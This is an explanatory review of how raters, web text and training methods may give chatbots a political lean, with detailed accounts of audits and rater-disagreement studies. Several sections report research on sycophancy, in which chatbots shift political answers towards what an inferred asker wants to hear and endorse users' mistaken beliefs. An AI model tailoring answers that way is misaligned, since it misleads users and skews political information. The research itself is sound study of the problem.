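# Political feedback loops between raters, AI-generated text and language models

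## How raters and web text shape a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text by estimating which word is likely to come next. Developers train these models on text written by people, much of it from the web, and on the judgements of raters, who score or compare a model's answers. The developers adjust the model towards the answers raters favour. Web text includes party speeches, newspapers and arguments between strangers, and raters have their own political views.

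According to the literature review in *MillStone* (2025), several studies have placed chatbots somewhat left of centre on quizzes mostly about American politics. The cause of this tilt is disputed. There is also a worry that it might pass into later models' training data and grow, because chatbots now write some of the web's text and inform some of the people who rate answers.

### The stages of training

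Training starts by producing a base model, which learns to predict text. The developer gathers a training corpus, the collection of text the model will learn from, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not mark whether a passage is true or fair.

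Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest example is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code of every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter third stage on long documents.

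A base model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based charities and other fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped. This difference matters for politics because a base model can continue a socialist pamphlet or a conservative editorial with equal fluency, and the later training gives a chatbot a usual way of answering.

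That later training begins with imitation. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them, using the same prediction procedure, until it reliably replies in that form. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that followed most of the Olmo 3 recipe for this phase, used 2.1 million such examples and then 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. These pairs are called preference data, and they record which answer a person or an automated system judged better. The preferred answer may still be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternative shown.

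One way to use preference data is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how raters will split between the answers. If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A, a gap of 1 in its favor fits their ratings, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts that about 95 raters in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.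 The formula combines all raters into one signal, which is called pooling, and does not account for who they were. If the 27 raters who disagreed all belonged to one party, their disagreement would shrink the gap in the same way as carelessness would.

The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, and the strength of that penalty, β, determines how a split among raters carries over to the chatbot. In the exact solution that Lambert derives, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the chatbot began equally likely to give either answer and the reward gap is 1, as above. With β at 1, it ends up choosing A 73% of the time, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.25, it chooses A 98% of the time. A majority among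 raters can therefore become near-uniformity in the chatbot without any rater holding a stronger view. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) states that reward models with the same rankings produce the same trained model, which seems too strong because the size of the gaps matters as well as their order.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each score with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the current chatbot divided by its probability under the starting model. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO still implicitly fits a reward to the same preference data, so a political pattern in that data can reach the chatbot through either method. Olmo 3 went through imitation, then DPO, then a round of reinforcement learning that relies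 heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, whereas few contested political questions have checkable answers.

It is harder to find out who the raters are than how the formula works. Lambert describes professional workforces, hired through data companies that charge hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and ordinary users who click a thumb up or down. Increasingly, another model does the judging, and the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest chatbots is unknown. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used the difference in size between two models instead of a rater's opinion. They took preferred answers from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and rejected answers from a tiny one.

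Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion in all the stages after the base model, a ratio of about 130 to one. That ratio doesn't measure how much each stage influences the model's answers. According to one view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge from the corpus, and later training only teaches it which manner to adopt with users. Lambert thinks this was always too simple and fits less well as companies spend more on the later stages. Even if the hypothesis were correct, the choice of manner could be political.

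### Lean, stance and framing

Consider a bill to repeal the American tax on large inheritances. A chatbot asked for a summary might write any of these:

- The bill would repeal the federal estate tax.
- The bill would give the heirs of the richest families another tax break.
- The bill would end the death tax on family farms and businesses.

None of them takes a stance, meaning a position on the issue such as "Congress should pass the bill". They differ in partisan framing, which is the emphasis, words or omissions typical of one political side. Even the first, which uses the ordinary name of the tax, can't be assumed neutral, because Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)* lists "estate taxes" as the Democrats' term and "death taxes" as the Republicans'. A political lean is a consistent tilt of answers or scores towards one side, as measured by a stated test. Establishing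 a lean would therefore take more than one loaded summary, such as a thousand summaries that mostly tilt the same way.

*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016), which the Chicago Booth article draws on, analysed speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. It estimated how often an observer who knew each party's habits of speech could guess a speaker's party from one minute of talk. The figure was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the rise came from the parties using different words for the same topic rather than choosing different topics. Learning which words go with which party can therefore help a model predict recent political text.

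Tests of chatbots often miss framing. A multiple-choice questionnaire records stances, so a model could give balanced answers to every item and still write one-sided summaries. For this reason, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) measures emphasis and tone separately. Framing is also harder to score than stance. Two outlets can report the same event but emphasize different values and causes, and *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) notes that human judges do not always agree on whether the result is biased.

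Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, treats polarization as a relation between groups that are far apart and whose members are alike. A single chatbot can lean politically, but polarization requires at least two groups of people or chatbots. Ideological polarization concerns people's political positions, which surveys commonly measure by asking respondents to place themselves on a left-right scale. Affective polarization concerns feelings about the parties, usually measured with a "feeling thermometer" that typically runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Under Mehlhaff's definition, a public can polarize without anyone becoming more extreme if people sort themselves into the party that already fits their views. Kenworthy (2025), in *The Good Society*, thinks the American public has sorted in this way, while its elected representatives have both sorted and become more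 extreme.

"Left" and "right" in this research are mostly American categories. One well-known experiment counts the statement that government should heavily subsidize health care as left-leaning, though many European conservatives would agree with it. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing models with social media posts from ruling and opposition politicians in each country. The results varied by country, by model and by how the researchers asked the question, which is a reason for caution about applying American findings to other countries.

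### The four links of the suspected loop

The suspicion that a political lean could feed on itself breaks down into four claims about cause and effect:

1. Raters' politics affect their ratings.
2. Ratings affect the model.
3. Training text affects the model.
4. The model's output affects people and web text, which go on to train the next model.

The full loop needs all four. If liberal and conservative raters scored answers identically, for instance, a change in the public's politics would not affect the preference data. A shorter loop, in which model-written text goes back into the training corpus, could run without raters.

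A closed loop amplifies a political lean only if each round's output leans further than its input. Otherwise the lean stays level or fades. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports amplification in a model that labelled images, with its labels added to the data for the next round of training. In image categories where 20% to 40% of the people were women, the share that the model labelled as women tended to fall below 10% within 16 rounds. The experiment did not involve politics, and its model learned from its own labels far more directly than a chatbot learns from the web.

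In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a different political loop, in which Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, each company trains on feedback from its own users, and the growing differences influence which chatbot people choose next. This loop would move chatbots apart, while the one above could push them all the same way. They tested the training step on real models with synthetic feedback but had to simulate the full cycle, and they call it an open question whether the process sustains itself in practice.

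### Rival explanations for a lean

If a chatbot leans left on some test, its raters are an obvious possible cause. Researchers can check this by changing the raters, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the model's answers shift politically.

Training text is another possible source of political lean. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) traced political leanings in models to the political content of their corpora, and warned that even inoffensive text with diverse opinions can be subtly unbalanced. If text is the source, the base model should already show some lean before raters see any answers. However, the effects of text and raters are hard to separate because a reward model starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes part of the reward model's values to the corpus. If so, a skewed score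 may not reflect a skewed rater.

A third possibility is that developers introduced the lean, deliberately or not, through the example answers they select and the instructions they write for raters. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models from seven companies with their chat versions by asking each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Six of the seven chat versions had shifted in the direction expected from the maker's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Seven companies is a small sample, and Bladon and Bent accept that a base model may hold preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. The "humans" in the title include both raters and the developers who instruct them,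 and comparing models before and after training cannot separate the two groups' effects.

A model's political lean might come partly from factual accuracy rather than anyone's bias. If the evidence on an issue favours one party's position, a model trained to be accurate will sound like that party. Suyash Fulay, Jad Kabbara and colleagues at MIT trained reward models only on true and false statements about simple facts, such as the location of the British Museum, and the models still scored left-leaning statements higher, as MIT News reported in *Some language reward models exhibit political bias* (2024). The tilt was strong on climate and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes. Accuracy is a plausible explanation for the tilt on climate, but it is less clear how training on such facts would produce one on unions.

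Finally, the measurement may be at fault. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to what the user seems to believe or want, and a political questionnaire may suggest a certain kind of user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 partisan survey questions to six chatbots. Under the default prompt, with no introduction, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure dropped to 14–43%. Törnberg and Schimmel do not conclude that the lean is imaginary, since it appears under the default prompt. But a score that changes this much with one sentence about the asker cannot be a fixed property of the model, and a difference in scores between generations of chatbots could reflect a change in the model's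 inference about who is asking.

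## Audits of chatbots' political lean

Most audits of political lean use a questionnaire written for people. A researcher gives a chatbot each item, asks it to pick one of the listed answers, and places the total score on a left-right scale. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel used this test as the baseline for their experiment with partisan askers. They collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

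Törnberg and Schimmel took their items from three questionnaires. The Political Compass Test is a popular web quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Another 25 items came from a quiz that sorts Americans into political types, made by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The largest set was 1,540 questions that Pew asked its survey panel between 2017 and 2021. Pew recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could compare a chatbot with actual voters instead of relying on a quiz-writer's idea of what is left-wing.

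### Measuring the distance from voters

The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. For example, on a question with four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", Democrats might split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. In the main experiment the chatbot answered each question once, so the distance is the average number of steps between the survey respondents' answers and the chatbot's. If the chatbot picks "favour", Democrats are on average 0.75 steps away and Republicans 1.2, so its answer counts as closer to the Democrats. Dividing by the largest possible distance, here three steps, makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

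When the asker did not introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57–63% of all 1,540 questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 that divided the parties most. All six models also scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, although its design slightly favours right-wing scores. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the test, so a tendency to agree with any statement moves the score to the right.

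They then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." That cut the share of answers closer to Democrats on the 500 partisan questions to 14–43%, while the matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. Claiming to be a university researcher auditing AI made almost no difference. Measured by distance, the conservative sentence moved answers 0.081 towards Republicans on average, and the progressive one moved them 0.010 towards Democrats.

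Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already assume a questionnaire with no introduction comes from someone who hopes for left-wing answers, so telling them the asker is progressive adds little. To check, they asked the models which option "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models named the Democrats' option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. They named the Democrats' option 87% of the time when the asker was introduced as progressive and 19% when the asker was introduced as conservative.

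### A ceiling on leftward movement

A simpler explanation for the eightfold difference is that an answer already near the left end of the scale has little room to move further left, regardless of why it is there.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling, and use it to argue against the idea that models resist conservative askers. The models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for the progressive one (−0.79). They interpret this as a sign that models adjust to their audience. But if the conservative sentence brought every model to the same end point, those that started further left would have moved further, whether their starting point came from a guess about the asker or from a lean acquired in training. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance.

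Part of the ceiling comes from the measure. In the example above, a chatbot that moves from "favour" to "strongly favour" stays 0.75 steps from the Democrats, while its distance from the Republicans grows from 1.2 to 2. Törnberg and Schimmel measured leftward movement by distance from Democrats, so this move would not count. Counting questions instead gives a smaller asymmetry, with 28–62 percentage points to the right against 10–17 to the left. When they averaged four runs, the leftward shift shrank from 0.010 to zero, so no meaningful ratio can be calculated. The models clearly moved more to the right than to the left, but "eightfold" is too exact a figure for the difference.

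The question about what the asker wants to hear is more direct evidence, but the models gave that guess and their own answer in the same reply, so one may have influenced the other. Asked to describe the default asker in words, they named a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94% of the time, and placed that person almost exactly at the centre, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Törnberg and Schimmel also tried a student, an "ordinary American" and a retiree with a survey from the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, none of the three moved the answers more than 0.035 away from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The source of the default lean remains open, because if it came mostly from tailoring answers to a liberal academic, changing the asker to a retiree should have removed much of it.

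A model might also take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, avoided this by having language models play users who had political personas but never stated their ideology. Over several turns on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The effect was strongest for extreme personas. However, simulated users may reveal their politics more steadily than real users do.

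### Why ratings would teach agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The newest analysis of how such a mild preference grows in training is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model method.

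When a user states a mistaken belief, some possible answers endorse it and others correct it. The reward model can learn to favour one kind only from comparisons between the two. If 62% of raters choose the endorsement, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 0.5 higher than the correction. If all endorsing answers earn one score and all correcting answers another, and the penalty β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that endorsed the belief 30% of the time before this training would then endorse it 76% of the time. One that started at 1% would reach only 7%, because the same multiplier applies to much lower odds.

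Real scores vary within each group. Under light training, the gap between the groups' average scores determines the direction, but under heavy training a few endorsing answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh corrections that score better on average.

This bias need not favour a party. Raters who reward agreement with both liberal and conservative users would teach the model to agree with users, even if the pool of raters were politically balanced. Preference data could therefore produce the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel observed without leaning left or right. Shapira and colleagues also suggest a second route, in which raters favour answers that match their own beliefs and happen to share those beliefs with the user. They conjecture that this effect would be strongest where the same person writes the question and rates the answers. The raters' politics would matter in this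 second route.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions containing such a mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Repeatedly picking the highest-scoring answer raised sycophancy on those questions and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test political opinions.

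Direct measurements of preference data have since weakened the claim that raters favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected answer was, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In Community Alignment, with raters from five countries, the margin was 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The claim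 is therefore true of some raters under some instructions, and moral claims are probably closer to politics than trivia questions are.

Sycophancy also appears before preference training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through their training stages. In one test, a user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. If the user's description had no effect on the answer, the model would side with the user half the time.

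| Model | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training raised Tülu 3's sycophancy score by 7.2 points, mostly on philosophy questions, but raised the other two models' scores little or not at all. Olmo 3's largest increase came in its last round of reinforcement learning. Across Yang and colleagues' three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons. However, these models are small, and larger chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used to train them. The small models may have learned raters' preference for agreement from those answers, and this experiment could not have detected that.

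"Sycophancy" may cover two behaviours with different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a source known to be unreliable. When a user merely objected to an answer already given, base models mostly kept it, but every later version changed its answer more often than its base model did. An asker's party affiliation comes before the question, as the suggestions did, so some of the political adjustment may be ordinary text prediction, since conservative opinions tend to follow the words "as a conservative Republican". This is a guess, because the study did not test party labels.

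### How format moves a score

Questionnaire results can depend on more than who is asking. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages. For each model they sampled 300 configurations that varied the instructions, language, answer labels, order of options and other details. On average across these configurations, most models scored as economically left and socially libertarian. But the results changed significantly with the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model could reason in its own words before choosing.

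Debevc and colleagues also worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies, affects neither, though Törnberg and Schimmel had coded it as left-wing. Random answers average out at the exact centre of the chart, as do those of a model that always picks the first option, if the researcher rotates the order of the options. So the near-centre scores of several of the smallest models may only mean that they were barely responding to the statements.

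Measures of a chatbot's political lean can depend on the prompt's instructions and the choice of questions. The Washington Post reported in 2026 that GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. The Post's prompt demanded no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got similar figures with the same prompt. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the added instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the replication also excluded questions on which few Democrats hold the supposedly left-wing view or few Republicans the right-wing one, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Over the same steps, Claude Opus 4.8's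 share fell from 38% to zero.

The last step changed the questions, so format does not account for the whole fall. The lean also did not disappear. When the author had other models score the remaining answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, even though most of them also presented the right's case. An audit that counts missing arguments can reach the opposite conclusion from one that looks for a preference among the arguments, even when both examine the same text.

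### Letting Americans judge

Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked people to judge the slant of models' answers instead of using a questionnaire. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements, as described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, and the averages for Google and DeepSeek were each statistically indistinguishable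 from neutral.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer was that abolition "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning, perhaps because of its omissions as well as its stance.

The agreement between parties is the most persuasive part of this result. If people called anything to the left of themselves left-wing, Democrats should have found many of these answers neutral. But as Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article, an answer that seems neutral may be wrong, and an accurate one may seem slanted. The three researchers said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they were assessing how the models' default answers look to users, whatever the companies intended.

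Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later run covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the strongest perceived left slant, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Partisans rated answers slanted their own way more highly than their opponents did. Yet Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality.

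This finding seems to conflict with the idea that raters reward agreement. If the people who supply preference data judged political answers as these Americans did, their pooled ratings should push a chatbot towards balance. But these raters read answers to a neutrally worded question, whereas the research on sycophancy concerns users who have just stated a belief. People may also call an answer slanted because they already think it is poor.

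Hall also points out that language models' grades of political slant often differ from what Americans perceive in the same text. He is criticizing the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own products, but the problem affects most recent audits, because independent researchers also use models as judges to avoid the expense of paying thousands of people.

### Writing tasks in Swedish

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write speeches, opinion pieces, social media captions and other texts before Sweden's election of September 2026. They paired each of 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro, with each of 77 writing tasks and asked every model for a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, making 148,302 requests in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then classified each text on a five-point scale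 from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it. Two human coders have yet to finish checking a sample of 540, so Gemini's error rate is unknown.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the proposals. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

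Grok took the conservative side on two proposals about gender, scoring −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The other five models averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, so they supported a reform and also the repeal of a similar one. This shows a problem with the method, because even the supposedly neutral request seems to have led models to argue for whatever was proposed. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals unless told to.

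Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. The centre-left Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but for Grok they were practically tied with the centre-right Moderates. No gap between parties was statistically significant for any model. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

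The scoring method is a reason for some caution about that middle position. The scale gives every party at least one point for or against each proposal. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score zero, and would therefore be nearest to the party with the fewest strong opinions, regardless of where that party stood. A score near zero can also hide disagreement among a model's texts. On the third legal gender, 11 of Grok's texts were wholly in favour and 20 wholly against.

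Grok's position in the Swedish test is the reverse of the one Americans gave it a year earlier. The Swedish test used a newer version, Grok 4.3, in a different language and on different issues, with a model as judge. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, points in the Chalmers press release to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That may be the reason, but the audits differ in too many ways to show that Grok's political lean changed.

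### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

All these audits questioned a chatbot that had no information about its user beyond the prompt, but many people use one that draws on months of earlier conversations. In the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes how a browser extension sent each political question through the participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the repeats let the team separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), with no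 indication of which answers had used memory.

Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations (just under 0.1 points on that scale) towards the user's party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice, both with memory on. The team thinks the answers differ in what they emphasise, since their sources and tone hardly changed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts such partisan framing as bias even when each fact is correct.

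This effect is much smaller than the swings in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. ChatGPT had to infer a user's politics from old conversations, if they contained any, and could write a full answer instead of choosing a lettered option. Comparing answers with memory on and off may slightly understate personalisation, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Some answers changed much more than the average. For example, one Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with it. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its figures preliminary, and they cover one company's chatbot over four days.

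### What each design can establish

| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with different askers (Törnberg and Schimmel) | How far answers to identical questions depend on who seems to be asking | What a chatbot writes when nobody forces a choice, or why it leans left by default |
| Judgements by the public (Polarization Research Lab) | How answers look to readers in each party | Whether a perceived slant departs from the evidence |
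| Writing tasks (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Differences between models, issue by issue, in texts that people might request | How readers would judge the texts, or what a user's history would change |
| Users' own accounts (Algorithms+Elections Project) | The effect of memory on answers that real users receive | The effect on votes, or the behaviour of other chatbots |

None of the four audits can show whether raters caused a lean, because each tests a finished chatbot, which combines the effects of the training corpus, the example answers, the ratings and the developer's instructions. They also cannot show a lean growing from one generation of models to the next, since that would require the same questions, format, judges and stated identity of the asker each time.

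## How raters of different politics disagree

The first link in the loop is the effect of raters' politics on their ratings. Researchers can test it without a chatbot by showing the same text to liberals and conservatives and comparing their scores. Much of the early work concerned toxic language, because the filters that flag offensive posts are trained on people's judgements of such posts.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. 59% were liberal and 29% were conservative. Each person rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes,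 including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

Conservatives found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Squaring these correlations shows that politics accounted for about 14% of the differences between raters on offensiveness and 19% on racism. The racist beliefs scale accounted for 26% and 33%. Views on free speech and on the harm of hate speech also predicted these ratings better than politics did.

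The pattern reversed for posts with swearing, which conservatives found more offensive, though politics accounted for only 3% of the variation. Because conservatives were not more lenient about every kind of post, a developer could not correct for their politics by adding a fixed amount to their scores.

Sap and colleagues then imitated an ordinary dataset, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of prejudiced posts, but politics alone no longer had a significant effect on those ratings. Conservatives, however, rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

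### Telling noise from group disagreement

Two Democrats often disagree about a text, so when a Democrat and a Republican disagree, party may not be the cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the text, the task and the rater. It also separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. Researchers can test whether party is a systematic cause by comparing how often two raters agree when they belong to the same party and when they belong to different parties.

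Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans choose between answers A and B:

| Case | Democrats choosing A | Republicans choosing A | Same-party pairs that agree | Cross-party pairs that agree | All raters choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mild party divide | 70% | 30% | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Strong party divide | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% | 50% |

Under the strong divide, two Democrats agree 82% of the time, either by both choosing A (0.9 × 0.9) or by both choosing B (0.1 × 0.1). A Democrat and a Republican agree only 18% of the time. Yet the pooled result is an even split in every row, so a reward model that fitted it exactly would give A and B the same score in all three cases. "Noise" here includes both carelessness and any lasting difference of taste between individuals that their party does not capture.

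### Offensive comments on cable news

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, using 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The ratings came from *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023), in which 247 Democrats, 262 Republicans and 217 independents rated how offensive they found the comments and predicted how offensive people of the other two affiliations would find them. Each comment had a median of 19 raters. The comments were more contentious than a random sample would be, because the researchers picked about half of them for containing the word "gun" or "abortion".

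To measure agreement within a group, Pandita and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two Democrats differ on 40% of comments, and would differ on 50% if their ratings were shuffled among the comments, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Without this correction, two people who called nearly everything offensive would seem to agree closely, even if they never made exceptions for the same comments.

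The researchers measured agreement between groups by applying a similar correction to pairs of one rater inside the group and one outside it. They then divided within-group agreement by between-group agreement, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. They also measured how well each group's most common rating for each comment matched the most common rating among everyone else. Finally, they shuffled the party labels among the raters 1,000 times and recalculated everything to see what results groups with no shared politics would produce.

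| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio | Match between majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 | 1.19 | 0.321 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.90 | 0.394 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 | 1.17 | 0.488 |
| Typical shuffled group | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.42 |

Independents agreed most, both with one another and with raters outside their group. Democrats agreed least with outsiders, and Republicans agreed least with one another. Republicans' ratings were slightly closer to those of non-Republicans than to those of other Republicans.

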